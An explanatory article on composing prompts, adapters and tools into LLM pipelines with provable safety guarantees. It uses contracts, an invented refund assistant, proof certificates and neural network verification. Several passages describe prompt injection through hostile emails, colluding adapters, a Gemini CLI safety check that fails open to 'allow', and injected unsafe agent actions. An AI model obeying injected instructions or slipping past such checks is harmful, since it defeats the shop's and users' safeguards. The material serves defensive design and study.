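# Composing prompts, adapters and tools into LLM pipelines with safety guarantees

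## The parts of an LLM pipeline and what a guarantee about the whole would say

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by predicting one fragment (a token) at a time. On its own it can only produce more text, so companies connect models to databases, search engines, other models and ordinary code. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) surveys the resulting "compound AI systems". A pipeline is a compound AI system that does a task through several model calls and tool calls connected by ordinary code. Different people usually build and test its parts at different times, and the safety question is whether their separate results establish anything about the finished pipeline.

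A part is a prompt stage, adapter, tool or check that is built separately. An interface is the point where one part's output becomes another part's input. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) represents a simple pipeline as a graph without loops, in which each node is a module and each arrow carries one module's output to the next. This graph is a good starting point, though it fits agents that choose their own next step less well.

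A prompt stage is one model call with a fixed instruction. Code inserts the incoming material into a template containing the instruction, sends the whole text to the model and passes the reply to the next stage, sometimes after tidying it. The model's weights don't change. The instruction affects the output only because it is in the context, the text that the model reads before it writes, and anything else in the context can affect the output in the same way.

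An adapter is a small set of trained changes to a model's weights, the numbers set in training that its behaviour depends on. Engineers add the adapter to a fixed base model, and the most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Because an adapter is a file of numbers, an engineer can't read it to get some idea of what it will do, as they could with an instruction. While loaded, it can affect every token the model produces, even on topics it wasn't meant for.

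A tool call is a request by the model for outside software to do something, such as read a file or send an email. The model itself only writes text, which gives the name of a tool and some arguments in a format that code can parse. The code then carries out the request, and some effects, such as a sent email, can't be undone. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a design in which the model can only request actions, and a small, audited piece of software permits or blocks them.

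Much of what models write in such systems controls software, and no person reads it. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, traced 917 model outputs through 40 popular open-source agents. They found that 48% could select the program's next step or run as code. Of those, 73% went only to software or to another model.

### A refund assistant

The example that follows is invented, and so are all its numbers. An online shop runs an assistant that handles refund requests by email.

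| Part | Job | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction (a prompt stage) | Turns the customer's email into a claim record: order number, date, amount, reason | The record disagrees with the email | 2% |
| Decision (a model with two adapters, refund policy and house style) | Approves or refuses the claim and drafts the reply | Given a correct record, the decision departs from the shop's policy | 3% |
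| Redactor (a check) | Removes personal data before anything goes out | Personal data remains in the text | 1% |
| Tools (ordinary code) | Look up records, pay refunds, send email | | |

The payment tool handles one request at a time, adds up the refunds already paid on an order, and rejects any request that would take the total above the price in the order record. The argument below relies on this behavior.

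### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose the shop's engineers report that the assistant is safe. They might mean that each part passed its own tests, which ran the extraction stage on sample emails and the redactor on sample drafts and gave the rates in the table. They might mean that the assembled pipeline passed its tests, because they fed it a thousand complete emails and checked what it paid and sent. Or they might mean that the whole is safe because of stated facts about the parts and how they connect, which is the only one of the three claims that is a compositional guarantee.

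A pipeline can fail even when each part works on its own. Suppose the extraction stage writes dates as day/month, but the refund-policy adapter was trained on month/day. Each part passes its own team's tests, but neither team tested the interface between them. In the pipeline, the adapter reads a purchase made on 3 May as one made on 5 March, and the assistant refuses a valid claim as too late.

An end-to-end test would probably catch that one, but its results apply only to the assembly and tasks tested. If the shop replaces the house-style adapter, the thousand results are for a pipeline it no longer uses. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh reviewed how auditors examine LLM systems and found that they mostly test either the model and its components in isolation or the finished application. An audit of the application may detect a failure without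 showing which combination of components caused it. Their argument rests on a brief reading of the audit literature, with no experiment, so it doesn't show how often this gap causes harm.

A compositional guarantee for the refund assistant could be that total refunds on an order never exceed the price in its record. Three facts support it: the payment tool rejects any request that would break the limit, the pipeline has no other way to move money, and no part of the pipeline can edit order records. The guarantee then holds whatever the email contains and whichever adapters are loaded, so the shop can replace the house-style adapter without checking the argument again. But the guarantee covers only the refund total, so the assistant could still refund the wrong order or refuse every honest customer without violating it.

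Computer scientists have studied this form of argument for decades. Hannemann and Bredereke's lecture notes on verifying concurrent programs, *Verifikation nebenläufiger Programme*, give the general rule that if each part satisfies its own specification, we can infer that the whole satisfies a specification derived from those, without looking inside the parts. The rule applies only if nothing the other parts do independently can affect whether a part's specification is true.

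In their example of what happens without the condition, two programs run side by side, one sending a single message on channel C and the other a single message on channel D, while a log records all traffic. Run alone, the first program satisfies "the log contains one message, on C", and the second satisfies the matching statement about D. If both statements had to hold when the programs run together, the log would have to contain only the C message and only the D message. Anything follows from this contradiction, including that the system is safe. Letting each specification mention only its own channel avoids the problem. The same mistake could occur in the refund assistant. "The customer receives exactly one email" may be true when the reply step is tested alone, but it becomes false once the payment tool also sends a receipt.

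### Guarantees that always hold and guarantees with a probability

The refund limit is guaranteed with certainty. If the payment code has no bug, the limit holds for every input and every output the model could produce on it. Under a probabilistic guarantee, a property fails with probability at most ε when inputs come from a stated source D. The redactor's 1% is a probabilistic claim, and it is incomplete until the shop names D, for instance "drafts that the decision model wrote in reply to last year's customer emails".

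A probabilistic claim can be precise. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a queue with random arrivals and service times, whose specification is unambiguous even though checking it takes statistics. The problem is D, because a customer who discovers wording that wins an undeserved refund will use it every time, and the decision model may fail nearly always on that wording. The 3% average over ordinary mail would still be correct, but it does not protect against that customer.

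The form of guarantee available depends mostly on where the engineers put the restriction. Weng and colleagues distinguish three strengths of restriction, and the refund limit could have any of them. The shop could write "never refund more than the customer paid" in the instruction, which fails whenever the model errs or follows instructions in a hostile email. It could have code check the amount, which fails only if the check has a bug. Or it could give the model no payment tool, so the model cannot break the rule. An instruction supports at best a probabilistic claim, while checking the amount in code or withholding the tool can support a claim that holds with certainty.

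No code check can settle whether a model's decision is fair or its reply courteous, and the same is true of most of what people want from a model, so some claims about a pipeline have to be probabilistic, and these claims have to be combined. The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single guardrail can certify everything an agent needs. It sketches separate layers, each with a probabilistic guarantee that supplies what the next layer assumes, and derives a bound for the system from the chain rule of probability. The difficult step in practice is ensuring that each layer's probability holds on the inputs that the previous layer actually delivers.

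### Why people want the compositional claim

Developers reuse pipeline parts and get them from different suppliers. In Neumann and Singh's example of a customer-service chatbot, one organisation provides the model, another hosts it, and a client's developer adds the safety filters and company knowledge. Each can usually see and control only its own piece. *Notes on Orc* (2017) gives a similar reason for composing specifications of ordinary programs: the source code of some components may not be available. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that large engineering teams have this problem even inside one company, because each group can verify only its own portion and someone must then draw a conclusion about the system.

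The other reason is the number of possible pipelines. Suppose the shop grows to 4 extraction prompts, 10 refund-policy adapters (one per country), 6 house-style adapters (one per brand) and 3 email tools. These 23 parts can form 4 × 10 × 6 × 3 = 720 pipelines. With 500 test emails each, testing the parts takes 11,500 runs and testing every pipeline takes 360,000. Each new country adds another 72 pipelines. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) concludes that testing adapters one at a time is not enough, because adapters that are safe individually can be unsafe together, and that a large public collection has too many combinations to test.

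Evidence about parts also comes in forms that there is no known way to combine. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes explicit rules for combining them and applies the rules to an illustrative chatbot. One rule merges two document collections by averaging their accuracies, weighted by size, so 8,000 documents at 95% and 2,000 at 80% give 10,000 at 92%. If accuracy means the share of correct documents, that rule is exact, because merging doesn't change any document. This justification doesn't extend to a weighted average over the parts of a pipeline, because those parts change what the others receive.

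### What ordinary software has and a language model lacks

In ordinary software, a guarantee about the whole system can often be derived from guarantees about its parts. *Dezyne* (2021) describes a method in which every component has an interface that fixes its permitted behaviour. If two components each conform to their interfaces, so does the pair, so proving every component correct proves the complete system correct. *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, a paper from a 1997 symposium on the subject, calls this approach "rather silly". Where the approach works, it relies on typed interfaces, isolated state and written specifications.

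A language model can have something close to a typed interface. Many providers now let developers require replies to match a given format, so the shop can require a claim record with an order number, a date and an amount. As Stoica and colleagues note, such formats mostly constrain the syntax of an output and not its meaning. For example, a correctly formatted record can still contain another customer's order number.

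The model falls furthest short on isolated state. When ordinary code calls a database, a parameterised query keeps the customer's text separate from the command, so the database can never run that text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a prompt has no such boundary. The shop's instruction and the customer's email reach the model as one run of tokens, so a sentence in the email can act as an instruction (a prompt injection). He thinks complete prevention may never be possible and advises designers to rely on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. The payment tool fills that role here. Adapters also share state, because they change the same base model.

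Attackers can also exploit the connections between defences. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), an injection detector, a filter on retrieved documents, a safety classifier and a tool's input format may each work well alone and still fail when an attacker chains them over a long interaction. The survey lists compositional security guarantees as an open problem.

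Written specifications are missing mostly because prompts are imprecise. "Approve recent claims for damaged goods" leaves open how recent and how damaged. Stoica and colleagues distinguish describing the task from describing how to verify the result, and prompts tend to do both poorly. The shop can make the wording more precise, for example by setting a limit of 30 days. Verification is harder because checking that a claim record matches an email requires reading the email again, which was the extraction stage's whole job. Stoica and colleagues cite an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer the wrong refund policy, which the airline eventually had to honour. Checking the format of the reply would not have caught that error. The usual remedy is a contract, which states what a part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using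 Contracts* (2026), for example, an agent must keep refunds within an authorized limit, provided that a policy service supplies valid authorization.

The program around the model can supply some of what the model lacks, though developers seldom supply all of it. Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where agents call a model. For each, one LLM agent used a description of the task to work out what the program should enforce, without seeing the code, and another extracted what the code did enforce. Human reviewers checked the results. The program had checks both before and after the call at 82% of the places, but met every expected requirement at only 5.3%. Other analysts might have written somewhat different requirements, and the researchers' screening set aside 83% of the individual gaps as posing no exploitable threat, so the result does not mean that 95% of the calls were dangerous. The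 researchers managed to trigger 38 weaknesses. A small patch in ordinary code stopped the original exploit every time, though 15 of the fixes left some variant or related path open.

One of their cases shows how the connection between sound parts can make a pipeline unsafe. Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has an optional safety check that uses a model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code returns "allow". Two later guards would block the call if they received an error, but they receive the approval instead.

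## Writing a contract for each part

Engineers can more easily spot a mismatch like the one in Gemini CLI if they write down what each part requires and provides. The standard format is an assume-guarantee contract.

A contract is a pair (A, G). The assumption A describes the circumstances in which the part has to work, and the guarantee G describes what the part delivers in those circumstances. A behaviour is one complete run of the part, including its inputs and outputs. The part satisfies the contract if each of its behaviours either lies in G or breaks A. If a run breaks A, the part can do anything in that run and still satisfy the contract. Any part therefore satisfies a contract whose assumption never holds, whatever the guarantee, so the assumption deserves at least as much scrutiny as the guarantee.

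Suppose that two parts run in sequence, part 1 satisfies (A₁, G₁), part 2 satisfies (A₂, G₂), and G₁ implies A₂. Then the pair satisfies (A₁, G₂). In any run where A₁ holds, part 1 delivers G₁, which implies A₂, so part 2 delivers G₂. The only new work is checking that G₁ implies A₂.

The rule derives from one Tony Hoare published in 1969 for proving ordinary programs correct. Hoare wrote {P} S {Q} to mean that if condition P holds before program S runs, then Q holds once S finishes. Under his sequencing rule, {P} S {Q} and {Q} T {R} imply {P} S; T {R}. The shared condition Q corresponds to the interface.

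Hoare's rule assumes that nothing else interferes while S and T run. In the early 1980s Cliff Jones dropped that assumption for programs that run at the same time and share memory. In his rely-guarantee method, each program also has a rely condition, which limits the changes other programs may make while it runs, and a guarantee condition, which limits the changes it makes itself. The refund limit already depended on something like a rely condition. Because no other part can edit order records, the payment tool can rely on the price staying the same between reading it and paying.

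### Contracts for the refund assistant

The shop's engineers might write these contracts for three of its parts.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction stage | The email is in English and concerns one order | The record gives the order number, date, amount and reason as the email gives them, with the date written year-month-day |
| Decision model | The record agrees with the email, the date is written year-month-day, and the record includes any condition that the customer attached to the request | The decision follows the refund policy, and the reply is plain English text of at most 300 words |
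| Redactor | The text is plain English text of at most 500 words | The text contains no personal data |

The failure rate measured in each part's tests is the rate at which that part breaks its contract. For example, the decision model failed to meet G in 3% of the test runs where A held. Combining these rates along a pipeline takes some care. For now, suppose that every part always meets its contract.

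The join between the decision model and the redactor is valid because the decision model's guarantee implies the redactor's assumption. The decision model outputs plain English text of at most 300 words, and the redactor accepts plain English text of up to 500. If the redactor could handle only 200 words, the join would be invalid, even if most replies were shorter than that.

The joined contract covers personal data, but it doesn't ensure that the reply still states the decision correctly, because the redactor edits the text after the decision model is done. If the redactor mistakes an order number for a phone number and deletes it, the customer may not know which order the reply is about. For the decision model's guarantee to hold in the reply the customer receives, the redactor's contract must also require it to change nothing except personal data.

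The extraction stage doesn't guarantee everything the decision model assumes. Suppose a customer writes, "The lamp arrived broken. Please refund me, unless you can send a new one by Friday." The extraction stage returns the correct order number, date, amount and reason, so it meets its contract. The decision model sees a valid claim for damaged goods and approves the refund, although the shop has plenty of lamps and the customer would rather have one. The decision model has met its contract too, because the contract only applies when its assumption holds, and the missing condition breaks that assumption. Testing each stage separately would miss this problem, as it missed the mismatched date formats. Comparing the two stages' rows in the table reveals it, because the decision model assumes that the record includes the customer's conditions and the extraction stage doesn't guarantee that it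 will.

Each possible repair has a drawback. The shop could add a field for conditions and have the extraction stage guarantee it, but that stage already gets 2% of records wrong, and this would make its job harder. The shop could weaken the decision model's assumption by letting it read the original email, but then any hostile instruction in the email would reach the model that approves refunds. Or ordinary code could send every email containing "unless" or "if" to a person. That would catch the lamp email, but it would miss "only refund me once you've run out" and send staff many emails that didn't need their attention.

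No earlier part of the pipeline can guarantee some assumptions. For example, the extraction stage assumes that an email concerns one order. Only the customer can make that true, so the assumption becomes part of the whole pipeline's contract unless code checks it when the email arrives. This matters most for hostile emails. If the shop writes "the email contains no instructions aimed at the model" into A, every part can satisfy its contract while the pipeline guarantees nothing about the emails an attacker would send.

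Bensalem and colleagues propose softening this all-or-nothing behaviour with "robust" contracts, in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee by at most a proportionate amount. This requires a way to measure how much two behaviours differ in meaning, and they acknowledge that nobody yet has one for the range of meanings that language models handle.

### When two parts rely on each other

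The joining rule applies to parts connected in one direction, but some pipelines have loops. Suppose the shop lets customers write back, and both models keep notes in a shared case file that must never contain a card number. The extraction stage and the decision model each guarantee a clean note if the file they read is clean, so each part's guarantee supplies the other's assumption. As plain logic, this is circular and doesn't prove that the file stays clean. If the file contained a card number and both parts kept copying it into their notes, both would still satisfy their contracts.

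Induction over time makes the argument sound. The case file starts empty, so it is clean before step 1. Suppose it has been clean through step n. Whichever part writes at step n + 1 has read only a clean file, so its assumption holds, its note is clean, and the file remains clean. The file is therefore clean after every step. Besides the clean start, this requires each output at step n + 1 to depend only on what happened through step n. If the two parts wrote at the same time, each relying on what the other was about to write, neither part's assumption would already be established.

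The property must also fail at a definite moment, as "no card number in the file" does. The induction doesn't work for claims that something will eventually happen. Suppose the extraction stage must send a record once the decision model requests one, and the decision model must request one once it receives a record. Both can wait forever without breaking either contract. The contracts must also hold without exception, because once a single card number is in the file, no later step can rely on the assumption.

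*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) applies circular contracts to teams of learning agents. In its smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0, even when the team would get more reward if agent 1 chose 1. Under a contract that requires agent 2 to always choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1.

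Brorholt and colleagues earlier put the agents in a fixed order and let each rely only on guarantees from agents before it. Adalat and colleagues instead certify all the obligations together. They turn each obligation into a small state machine with "bad" states that mark a violation, combine these machines with a model of the environment, and compute a set of states where the agents can stay without violating any obligation. This requires a finite model of the environment that is exact for the safety question. Nobody has such a model of an LLM reading customer email, so in the refund assistant circular reasoning is practical mainly for properties that ordinary code enforces at every step. For example, a filter can keep anything formatted like a card number out of the case file.

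### Three layers of checks for an agent

Bensalem and colleagues build their whole architecture from the joining rule and attach a probability to each guarantee. In their example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check that the residents are hydrated and well, bring water if needed, and disturb nobody during rest periods. A language model turns this request into a plan, which three layers then check.

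The user layer works before any sensor reading. It assumes that an authorised person made the request, and guarantees that the plan visits only permitted rooms and breaks no policy. The operational layer assumes that this guarantee holds and compares the plan with the current state of the building. It blocks the visit to room 15, which is closed for a clinical procedure, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor. It guarantees that the robot stays within the conditions its certification covers. The functional layer assumes those conditions hold, runs continuously while the robot moves, and guarantees that the robot hits nobody and never presses too hard. When a resident steps into the corridor, this layer stops the robot.

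They argue that a single layer cannot suffice because facts become available at different times. If two runs have the same plan but Room 15 is open in only one, a checker that sees only the plan must give both the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. The same problem arises when two runs share a plan and a building but only one ends in a collision. Waiting until all the facts are in doesn't help, because by then an unauthorised plan may have done something irreversible. They conclude that any design with fewer than three independently certified stages either leaves some kind of safety uncertified or carries out the three stages inside one component.

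A single program that checks the plan, then the building, then the motion counts as three hidden layers, so the result doesn't rule out putting everything in one component. It does support the claim that the checks have to happen at different times, and that auditors can examine them separately only if the boundaries are explicit. The number three is partly specific to robots. The refund assistant has no motion to control, but the point about timing still applies to it. A check on the draft decision can't detect another refund that goes through on the same order a second before payment, but the payment tool can.

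Bensalem and colleagues also respond to people who would rather train safety into the model, arguing that training and contracts complement each other. They doubt that training could ever replace contracts where certification is required, but they leave the question open and argue it only briefly. They agree that yes-or-no guarantees are preferable where available, but argue that a whole system can't have them when the model samples its output and the sensors are noisy. Narrower properties, such as the refund limit, can still have them. Because three checks in a row take time, Bensalem and colleagues restrict the proposal to agents that plan slowly enough to allow for the delay.

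The contracts cover safety but not usefulness, so a layer that blocked every action would pass. This is the objection the paper can do least to answer. It has no theory of the trade-off between safety and usefulness, but it cites one system, VeriGuard, that nearly eliminated successful attacks without losing much task success. No experiment has tested the three layers together, and the paper describes its probability bounds as "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates".

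### Certificates that a proof checker can verify

George Koomullil's *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* leaves the model unverified and proves properties of the ordinary computation around it. For a given response, software produces a certificate in Lean 4, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a small program called the kernel can check. A certificate is valid if the kernel accepts it and an audit finds that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and a declared list of assumptions. The audit is necessary because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof.

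One type of certificate covers answers based on retrieved documents. A model splits the answer into separate claims, and software records how strongly the documents support or contradict each one. In Koomullil's illustrative medical example, five claims have weights that total 8.0. The documents support the diagnosis (weight 3.0), the recommended drug (2.0) and the dose frequency (1.0). They contradict the claim that the allergy check was clear (1.5) and don't settle the follow-up schedule (0.5).

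The software keeps the set of claims with the highest total weight among those that meet every constraint. It drops the allergy and follow-up claims, and also the drug, because ordering the drug requires a supported allergy claim. The diagnosis and the dose frequency remain, with a total weight of 4.0. A proof checker can confirm that this is the best permitted answer. But the answer now includes a dose frequency for a drug it no longer recommends, because nobody wrote a constraint linking the two.

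The kernel has checked 22 types of certificate, made up of 46 declarations, and 17 of those depend on no axioms. A theorem about how far a small change in the input can spread has a checked proof for two layers, but the version for any number of layers is still only a specification. The "assurance card" that would accompany each response and summarise its certificates is also only a specification. Five assumptions will stay unproved even if the mathematical libraries come to cover everything else. One of them is that a model correctly recognises when a document contradicts a claim.

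The certificates for agent actions are the closest to Hoare's original scheme. Each action has a precondition and a postcondition, and the proofs compose across a whole sequence of actions without using any axioms. Koomullil tested the certificates by injecting unsafe actions in a file-system sandbox. They blocked 67% of these actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, but missed the 95% target he had set in advance. The gaps were in the preconditions rather than the proofs, and the log of the attacks that got through showed which clauses needed extending.

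### Saying what the part should guarantee

The main obstacle to this approach is specification, and incomplete preconditions are one case of it. A property is decidable if some procedure always finishes with the right yes or no, as for "the reply has at most 300 words". "The reply is harmless" has no decidable definition, because harm depends on who reads the reply and what they do next, which the text doesn't include. Koomullil accepts this limit and doesn't try to prove that an answer is correct about the world, since that would require a formal description of it.

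Code can't fully check even the redactor's guarantee. It can confirm that a text contains no string shaped like a phone number or an address, but "the woman who returned the blue pram to your Leeds branch" may identify someone without containing any such string. If the contract covers only what code can check, the shop can prove that the redactor meets it and still leak personal data.

A language model could perhaps translate the shop's rules into a formal language, but Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and concluded that this translation is the bottleneck. They report results for the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes a planning problem by its objects, initial facts and goal. Only 24.8% of translations by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were semantically correct when it was given no examples. The best model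 fine-tuned for the task reached 34.2%.

Both figures come from the benchmark *Planetarium* (2024), which checks whether each generated description is equivalent to a reference. GPT-4o's descriptions were valid and seemingly correct 94.4% of the time, so a validity check would have passed more than 90% of the wrong ones.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the translation figures Very Low, their lowest rating, which means further studies are likely to find substantially different results. The benchmark has only three simple domains, such as stacking blocks, and newer models may well do better. Progress is hard to measure because it requires checking what a translation means. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) could check meaning only in the same three domains, on problems averaging 8.2 objects, and compared structure instead in three others.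 For temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, Dantas and colleagues report that between 44.4% and 86.11% of translations were correct, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities.

A wrong translation can be worse than none, because a valid proof can make wrong decisions look correct. Suppose the refund policy allows 30 days from delivery, but the formal version counts from purchase. A verifier can prove that the decision follows the formal rule on every input, and the shop will still refuse valid claims. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance.

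### Checking every combination instead

Because contracts for the parts are hard to write, engineers might prefer to use model checking instead, in which a computer examines every state that the assembled system can reach. They would still need to state formally what the whole system must never do, so the translation problem remains. The number of states also grows very fast as parts are added. Five parts with 100 states each can have up to 100⁵, or ten billion, joint states.

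Dantas and colleagues describe results from complexity theory showing that, for a single agent and one common family of properties, the work grows only polynomially with the size of the model. For several agents running together, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of the components, and every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

Questions about strategy are harder still. One example is whether two agents together could force through a refund that neither could obtain alone. If the agents remember everything they have observed but can't see each other's internal state, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every such question correctly. Dantas and colleagues consider these conditions the realistic ones for LLM agents, which don't observe each other's internal reasoning.

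These results apply to whole classes of system, and a particular pipeline may be much easier to check. When ordinary code sets the order of the steps in advance, as in the refund assistant, a checker can ignore what happens inside the models and examine only the graph of steps. The survey describes one such tool, AgentProof, which handles graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of 18 workflows it checked, just over half failed a policy requiring a human checkpoint. A tool like this could confirm that every path from the decision model to the customer passes through the redactor.

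It can't do the same for an agent that chooses its steps as it goes. The verified systems in the survey handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Dantas and colleagues list assume-guarantee contracts as one way to reach longer plans and larger groups of agents.

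## What can be proved about a neural part

A contract for a part is of little use until someone shows that the part satisfies it. For a neural network, the strongest evidence would be a proof that covers every permitted input, including those no tester thought of. In neural network verification, researchers choose a region of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, then use a program called a verifier to try to prove that every input in the region leads to an output in the set. The region corresponds to the contract's assumption, and the set corresponds to its guarantee.

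*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves properties of 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and computes a score for each of five possible instructions. The drone follows the instruction with the lowest score. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 whenever the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. A single proof covers every combination of inputs in that region, which are too many to test individually.

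If the property is false, the verifier may find a counterexample, a specific input that violates the property, or it may run out of time without an answer.

### Why the worst case is hard

Each unit in these networks adds up its inputs with fixed weights and then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once a verifier fixes which units return zero, the network is linear, and standard methods can check the property quickly. But with 300 units, there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of zero and nonzero units to check.

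Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that breaks a given property is NP-complete. A method that is fast in every case is therefore unlikely to exist, because it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as scheduling, for which nobody has found one.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each joining three statements with "or", and asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. For a clause with values q₁, q₂ and q₃, a ReLU unit can compute

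y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If all three values are 0, y is 0. If one is 1, y is 1, and it stays at 1 when two or three values are 1, because the ReLU turns the negative number into zero. The y's for n clauses add up to n only when every clause is true. So a verifier that could always determine quickly whether the network can output n could solve every such puzzle quickly.

Many real problems are much easier than this. The Reluplex algorithm delays splitting into cases as long as it can, and in the 2017 experiments it could ignore many of the units.

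### What current tools can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on four of the benchmarks illustrate the range.

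| Network | Parameters | Property | α,β-CROWN's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label for every point in a box around a sentence's rewordings | 1,080 of 1,080 settled |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Acceptable scores throughout a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 settled |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 proved |
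| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label when chosen pixels change slightly | 18 of 18 proved |

Results on the aircraft networks show how much verification methods have improved. Early runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, each tool was allowed 116 seconds per property, and three tools settled all 186 properties.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 1,800 times as large as the larger vision transformer, yet the winner proved all of VGG16's properties. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, have a more complicated structure and more kinds of non-linear function. The designers of the transformer benchmark also removed images for which a simple method found a proof or an attack found a counterexample, so the remaining 200 are mostly hard to settle.

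Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200. It may be right, but the benchmark would seldom expose a false claim because its designers had removed the known counterexamples. Elsewhere in the main track, ACT returned ten results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds numbers, so a network can behave differently from its mathematical model when an output is very close to the limit.

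Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained to handle pixel changes of up to 2/255. It labelled 84% of test images correctly, and a verifier could certify 66%. When the same design was trained for changes of up to 8/255, accuracy fell to 57% and the certified share to 35%.

These vision transformers have two or three layers, while the language models in a pipeline have billions of parameters. According to *BEAVER* (2025), researchers generally consider sound verification of language models infeasible because of their size. *BEAVER* provides a weaker guarantee, an interval that is certain to contain the probability that a model's output meets a condition. Its program works through the possible replies, taking those with the most likely beginnings first. Suppose that, for one customer's email, it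 has found replies that follow the refund policy with a total probability of 93% and replies that break it with a total probability of 2%. The remaining 5% is unchecked, so the probability of a reply that breaks the policy is between 2% and 7%. More computing narrows the interval, but the result applies only to that email.

### Bounding a network one layer at a time

The best tools rely on bound propagation. In the simplest version, the verifier takes the range of each input, computes the range of values each unit in the first layer can produce, and uses those ranges as inputs to the next layer, continuing until it reaches the output. This applies the joining rule for contracts inside a network, because the range guaranteed by each layer becomes the next layer's assumption. If the final range lies within the acceptable set, the property holds.

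The calculated range always contains every true output, but it may be much wider than it needs to be. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and a layer computes x − x, which is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two x's as unrelated, so it allows one to be −1 while the other is 1 and gives a range of −2 to 2.

Tools such as α,β-CROWN reduce the problem by keeping each bound as a formula in the inputs, so that x − x cancels. ReLU isn't linear, so they enclose it between straight lines. Suppose x is between −1 and 1, and a network adds the outputs of two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The sum is |x|, which is at most 1. Interval bounds allow each unit to reach 1, so they give a maximum of 2. But on this range ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two bounds add up to 1, which is the true maximum.

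Few real networks give such a neat result, because the lines leave gaps that grow from layer to layer. The verifier can then split the problem, for instance into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, and bound each half separately. Each split tightens the bounds but adds another problem to solve. In the worst case, the number of problems grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains for solvers that split on every ReLU.

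The bound gets much looser with depth. Suppose a verifier has proved only that each of 32 layers multiplies the difference between two inputs by at most 1.5. The bound for all 32 layers together is then 1.5³², or about 431,000, which allows two inputs that differ by 0.001 to produce outputs that differ by 431.

The true figure can be tiny. Suppose the odd layers multiply one coordinate by 1.5 and another by 0.5, and the even layers do the reverse. Each pair of layers multiplies both coordinates by 0.75, so after 16 pairs any difference has shrunk to about 1% of its original size. The product bound is still 431,000, because it multiplies the largest stretch of each layer regardless of its direction. A pipeline contract that gives only the worst case for each stage has the same weakness.

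### Using the mechanism to shorten the proof

A verifier treats the weights as numbers and applies a general method to them. If researchers first work out what the network does with its input, they may be able to skip checking most cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer and, going by its dimensions, about 8,300 parameters. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

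A computer can prove the accuracy of a model with only 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs by running it on all of them, which takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. The researchers looked for a shorter proof. They found that the model gives each number roughly 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copies the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

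This explanation let them check only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), assuming the least favourable order. The proof then took about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and guaranteed 95.3% accuracy. A proof that relied on more of the explanation took 2²¹ operations but guaranteed only 70.2%. Both accuracies are averages over uniformly random inputs, so unlike the aircraft proofs, they don't rule out a failure on any particular input.

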